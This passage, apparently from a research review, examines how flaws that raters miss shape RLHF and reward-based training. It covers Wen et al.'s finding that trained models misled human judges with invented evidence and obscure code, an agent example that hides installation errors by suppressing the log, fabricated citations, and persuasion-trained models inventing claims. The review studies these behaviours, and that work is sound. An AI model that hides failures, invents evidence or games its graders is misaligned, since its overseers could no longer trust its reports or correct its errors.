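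These experiments show what systematic misses can do in principle, but they don't measure how much damage human misses cause. No human rater approves every answer that contains the word "python", and human blind spots are presumably less absolute and harder for a model to find. Some systematic misses do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which incomplete tests rewarded some wrong programs. This inflated the model's gain on those tests by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

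Misses and false alarms don't do equal harm either. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model learned to write Python from test results that the researchers had randomly made wrong. Gupta and Joshi compare two settings from that experiment in which $1 - m - f$ was 0.3. The model solved 14.6% of new problems on the first attempt when misses were the more common error and 16.0% when false alarms were, compared with 20.8% when the test results were correct. The 1.4-point gap between the two settings is small, but it suggests that developers should worry somewhat more about misses.

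### How much training still uses human labels?

Programs that check answers have replaced some human labels. Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models now rely on verifiable rewards, partly because nobody has to rate each answer. In medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a program often can't check the answer, researchers increasingly have language models grade answers against *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria.

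A limited search found no statement from an AI company about how much of its current training relies on human preference labels. These labels probably matter most where the goal is to please the user or where no test exists. Human misses can also affect training that uses answer keys, tests or rubrics, because people write or check many of them.

Answer keys provide the clearest evidence. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set of questions paired with database queries that answer them, and had to correct 372 (62%). Five models had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

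Zhu and Kang also tried a method meant to compensate for wrong rewards, but it did not consistently improve results on the BIRD data. The method assumes that errors occur at random and at a known rate, whereas real errors depend on the question. If the person who wrote a query misunderstood an ambiguous question, the grader rewards that misunderstanding every time the question comes up in training.

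Tests have a different weakness. They check only what their writer thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. They also report that on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, an attacker could find a known-incorrect change that passed the tests. A test suite that leaves out an unusual case misses the same bug every time, while a tired reviewer might catch it the next day.

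Rubrics can fail in the same way. If a doctor writes a rubric for advice about stomach pain and forgets to include a warning about appendicitis, even a perfect grader will give full marks to answers without the warning. Gupta and Joshi therefore distinguish grading mistakes from rubric mistakes, since a better grader fixes only the grading mistakes. In one comparison they cite, models scored 32.0 on a health benchmark when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when trained on rubrics written with them.

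Language-model graders also share blind spots. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the verdicts of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If each grader missed a flaw 73% of the time, nine independent graders would all miss it about 6% of the time, but two would both miss it 53% of the time. Model graders also miss some flaws that almost any human rater would catch. For example, researchers have got them to approve a response that consisted of a single colon.

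## Does training on such labels teach models to produce flaws that people miss?

Training on human approval can probably make a model's remaining errors harder to spot, but the best-known experiment on this has serious problems. To see why training might have this effect, suppose that a share $w$ of a model's answers are wrong, that reviewers miss a share $m$ of the wrong ones, and that they never reject a sound answer. The share of answers they approve is then

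$$1 - w(1 - m)$$

If 40% of answers are wrong and reviewers miss half of those, they approve 80% of all answers. Training could raise the approval rate to 90% by halving the number of wrong answers, but the rate would also reach 90% if the number stayed the same and reviewers came to miss 75% of them. A reward model that imitates these reviewers gives the same average score in both cases.

Invented citations are a good example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless they check, and that checking takes so much work that people who collect preference labels tend to skip it.

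A miss rate measured before training may therefore be too low afterwards. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Reviewers miss 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Errors missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 44 | 44% |
| Training removes most easy errors | 10 | 40 | 34 | 68% |
| Training turns most easy errors into hard ones | 10 | 90 | 74 | 74% |

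If training removes easy errors, the miss rate rises even though fewer errors get past the reviewers. If it turns easy errors into hard ones, the miss rate is only slightly higher, but more than twice as many errors get past them. To tell which happened, an experimenter also has to count the model's errors.

### Judging answers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted the flaws that people missed in two tasks. In one, a model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY data set and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers knew the right answer to every question, and they treated a program as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

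Wen and colleagues trained small open models, far weaker than current ones, with three different rewards. For the questions, they used two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the "general" one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they used no reward model and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

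People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and reading a passage of that length at a normal speed takes about 15 minutes. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the ability to run the code.

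| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate for wrong outputs, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The miss rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more than half the time.

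Wen and colleagues report that training barely improved correctness, and show the exact changes only in a chart. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward. That makes it possible to work out where the extra approval went. Approvals and wrong judgements both include the wrong answers that people accepted. Adding the two shares therefore counts those answers twice and every right answer once. The change in the share of wrong answers accepted is then

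$$\frac{9.4 + 7.4 - (-1.8)}{2} = 9.3 \text{ points}$$

If these figures all cover the same answers, almost the whole rise in approval came from people accepting more wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates can't have risen because training removed the easy errors. Each QuALITY question had two choices, so the model normally defended the same wrong choice both times and only its argument changed. Each rate probably rests on around 100 judgements. If so, the 24-point gap could be off by about 13 points in either direction by chance, which still leaves a clear increase.

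The judges also tried just as hard on the later outputs. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Most judges did worse on the later outputs, including 90% of those who checked programs.

After training, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, but were more likely to pass the simple tests that judges wrote. One such program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%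 of the full set, but often failed the first test a judge tried.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs automatically with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Success at detecting errors caused on purpose may not carry over to unintended ones, and the same caution applies to planted and natural flaws. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that the model may still have had an internal sign of its errors that this probe didn't find.

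### What the reward model could see

The human results may reflect a faulty training setup more than RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and report that the reward models for the QuALITY task were given the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models therefore could not check an argument against the text, and could reward little except how plausible it sounded.

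The model in training couldn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut its input to roughly a tenth of the average passage length. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that picks the same letter regardless of the question, and is rewarded for plausible arguments, will write many plausible arguments for wrong answers.

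They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model (Llama 3.1), and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with staying around 50% in the original experiment.

The model or the prompts must have contributed to the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, although Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't come back.

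They also didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. The trained model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those errors harder to spot than the ones it made before training. Its better accuracy is good evidence that it was learning to answer the questions, but the miss rate could also have risen.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the first author of the original study explained that the reward model wasn't given the passage because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. The original researchers also argue that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and that popular training software often cuts long inputs. These are reasonable grounds for testing a weak reward, but they don't support the claim that the study used a standard RLHF setup. A hurried rater can at least look up a suspicious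 quotation, and the judges in the earlier work had other sources of information. The published study also didn't mention that the passage was missing.

The programming result is probably more robust, because passing two tests doesn't depend on a passage. But the experiment's code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part. The reward also came from tests rather than human labels. But it agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), so it was a fair imitation of how these students checked code.

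As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the higher miss rates. It is still disputed whether the labels that companies collect are flawed enough to have the same effect.

### When part of the work is out of sight

A judge with more than three minutes could have caught more of these errors. But extra time doesn't help when the evidence of a flaw isn't in anything the rater sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software on a computer, and the rater sees only a log of what happened.

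The agent has already installed a graphics driver and can now either stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. If it tries, it can run the command normally, so that the log records any failure, or add `2>/dev/null`, which suppresses error messages. If the agent stops, or if a suppressed installation fails, the log shows only the driver.

Success is worth 11 points in total, stopping 1, and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth $-4 - r$, where $r$ is an extra penalty for hiding it. Suppose the rater sees a log with only the driver in it and believes with probability $s$ that it conceals a failure. She then values the log at

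$$(1 - s) \times 1 + s(-4 - r) = 1 - s(5 + r)$$

Hiding a failure looks better to her than showing it when this is greater than −4, or

$$s < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

To put numbers on this, let the penalty be 5, the chance of a successful installation 50%, and the rater's suspicion 20%. She values the quiet log at −1, which gives these averages:

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
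|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −1.0 |

RLHF trains the agent to do whatever gets the highest rating, so it learns to hide errors even though installing normally is better. The rater wasn't careless, and her 20% suspicion may even have been accurate for the agent she saw before training. After training, there is a hidden failure behind every log of this kind, so her estimate is far too low unless she learns that the agent has changed.

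With these numbers, suspicion above 50% would make normal installation look best. But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. If installation succeeded only 20% of the time, the agent should stop, because trying is worth −1 on average and stopping is worth 1. A rater with 60% suspicion would value the quiet log at −5, so the agent would learn to attempt the installation anyway and fail openly.

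Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the behaviour she values most isn't truly the best. Then, compared with the best behaviour, the agent must either make her overestimate its results more, or perform worse to keep her from underestimating them, or do both.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater whose choices follow her expected values in a regular way. It also assumes that her expectations, which can be mistaken, don't adapt to the trained agent. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training to account for what a simulated rater could see and believed. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF did not. But developers would first have to know what real raters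 believe about things they can't see, and Lang and colleagues show that even this isn't always enough.

This argument probably matters more for agents than for chatbots. A rater can see a summary and its source side by side, but an agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody reads.

### Fewer criticisms of larger models

Errors can also become harder to find when models aren't trained to win approval. In Saunders and colleagues' study of summaries, reviewers found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of outputs from the weakest models, but in more than 30% from the best ones. These models had learned by imitating human examples, not from a reward for approval, so the difference presumably came from the best models' greater ability.

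Better models may simply make fewer mistakes, or their mistakes may be subtler. The percentages fit both explanations. If the best models had flaws in 70% of their summaries and reviewers caught all of them, reviewers would find nothing wrong with 30%. If 90% had flaws and reviewers missed 22% of those, the result would be almost the same:

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.22 \approx 0.30$$

There is some evidence that subtler flaws are part of the explanation. Saunders and colleagues also had models critique only summaries in which a person had found a flaw. A given critic wrote fewer helpful critiques when the summary came from a larger model. This can't be because larger models wrote fewer flawed summaries, since every summary in the comparison had a flaw. But the larger models' summaries may have had fewer flaws each, which would give a critic less to point out. The comparison also leaves out flaws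 that people had missed, which are the most relevant here.

Larger models were also better critics, and their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of critiquing their summaries. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether this would still hold if developers trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from newer models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeated the before-and-after test with human judges on a leading model. The newer experiments measure misleading content but not whether people notice it.

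In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a test about shopping advice, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). Like other overall ratings, the satisfaction scores don't show whether evaluators overlooked the unverified claims or forgave them.

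*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's beliefs. In games with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one to more than six per game over 100 training steps. The listeners had set profiles such as "neutral" and "stubborn", so they were probably simulated. Few developers would reward persuasion alone, but the experiment shows how quickly false claims can increase when they raise the reward and nothing penalises them.

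### Do better-informed raters produce better models?

If overlooked flaws mislead training, labels from raters who catch more of them should produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues didn't test this with CriticGPT, and a limited search found no experiment that compared the errors of a model trained on labels from raters who used a critic model with those of a model trained on labels from raters who didn't.

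The closest test, *RLHS* (2025), gave raters information about the outcome instead of a critique. The feedback came after a simulation of what happened when a user followed the model's advice. *RLHS* then tested the trained models with 200 people in shopping scenarios. Users of the model trained with ordinary RLHF were slightly more satisfied at first, but their ratings fell significantly once they learned how their choice had turned out. The model trained with hindsight got higher ratings after the outcome was known and served users' actual needs better.

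This is encouraging, but seeing that a product lacks a promised feature is much easier than checking a critique of a difficult program. The researchers also separately compared human and AI feedback, so at least some of the training feedback probably came from a model.

Training the raters may help too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare behaviours by a particular rule. With one of the two rules tested, reward functions learned from their labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untrained group's labels. This supports the idea that better labels can improve behaviour, but the study wasn't about errors that people miss in text.

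Developers already combine human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on a small set of carefully checked human labels and a much larger set labelled by language models, which used the human labels as a guide. This method doesn't isolate the effect of a critic's help, because language models produce most of the labels.

The missing experiment is worth running partly because raters can adopt an AI helper's mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found. On one question in their study, about whether an explanation of a trade was misleading, all three unassisted raters gave the right answer. The three who saw a model's suggested answers all chose the wrong one, which the model favoured, and were less confident than the unassisted raters. If this happened across many labels, training could reward flaws that the critic misses. In a test of assisted labels, experts who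 did not use the critic should therefore count the trained model's errors.
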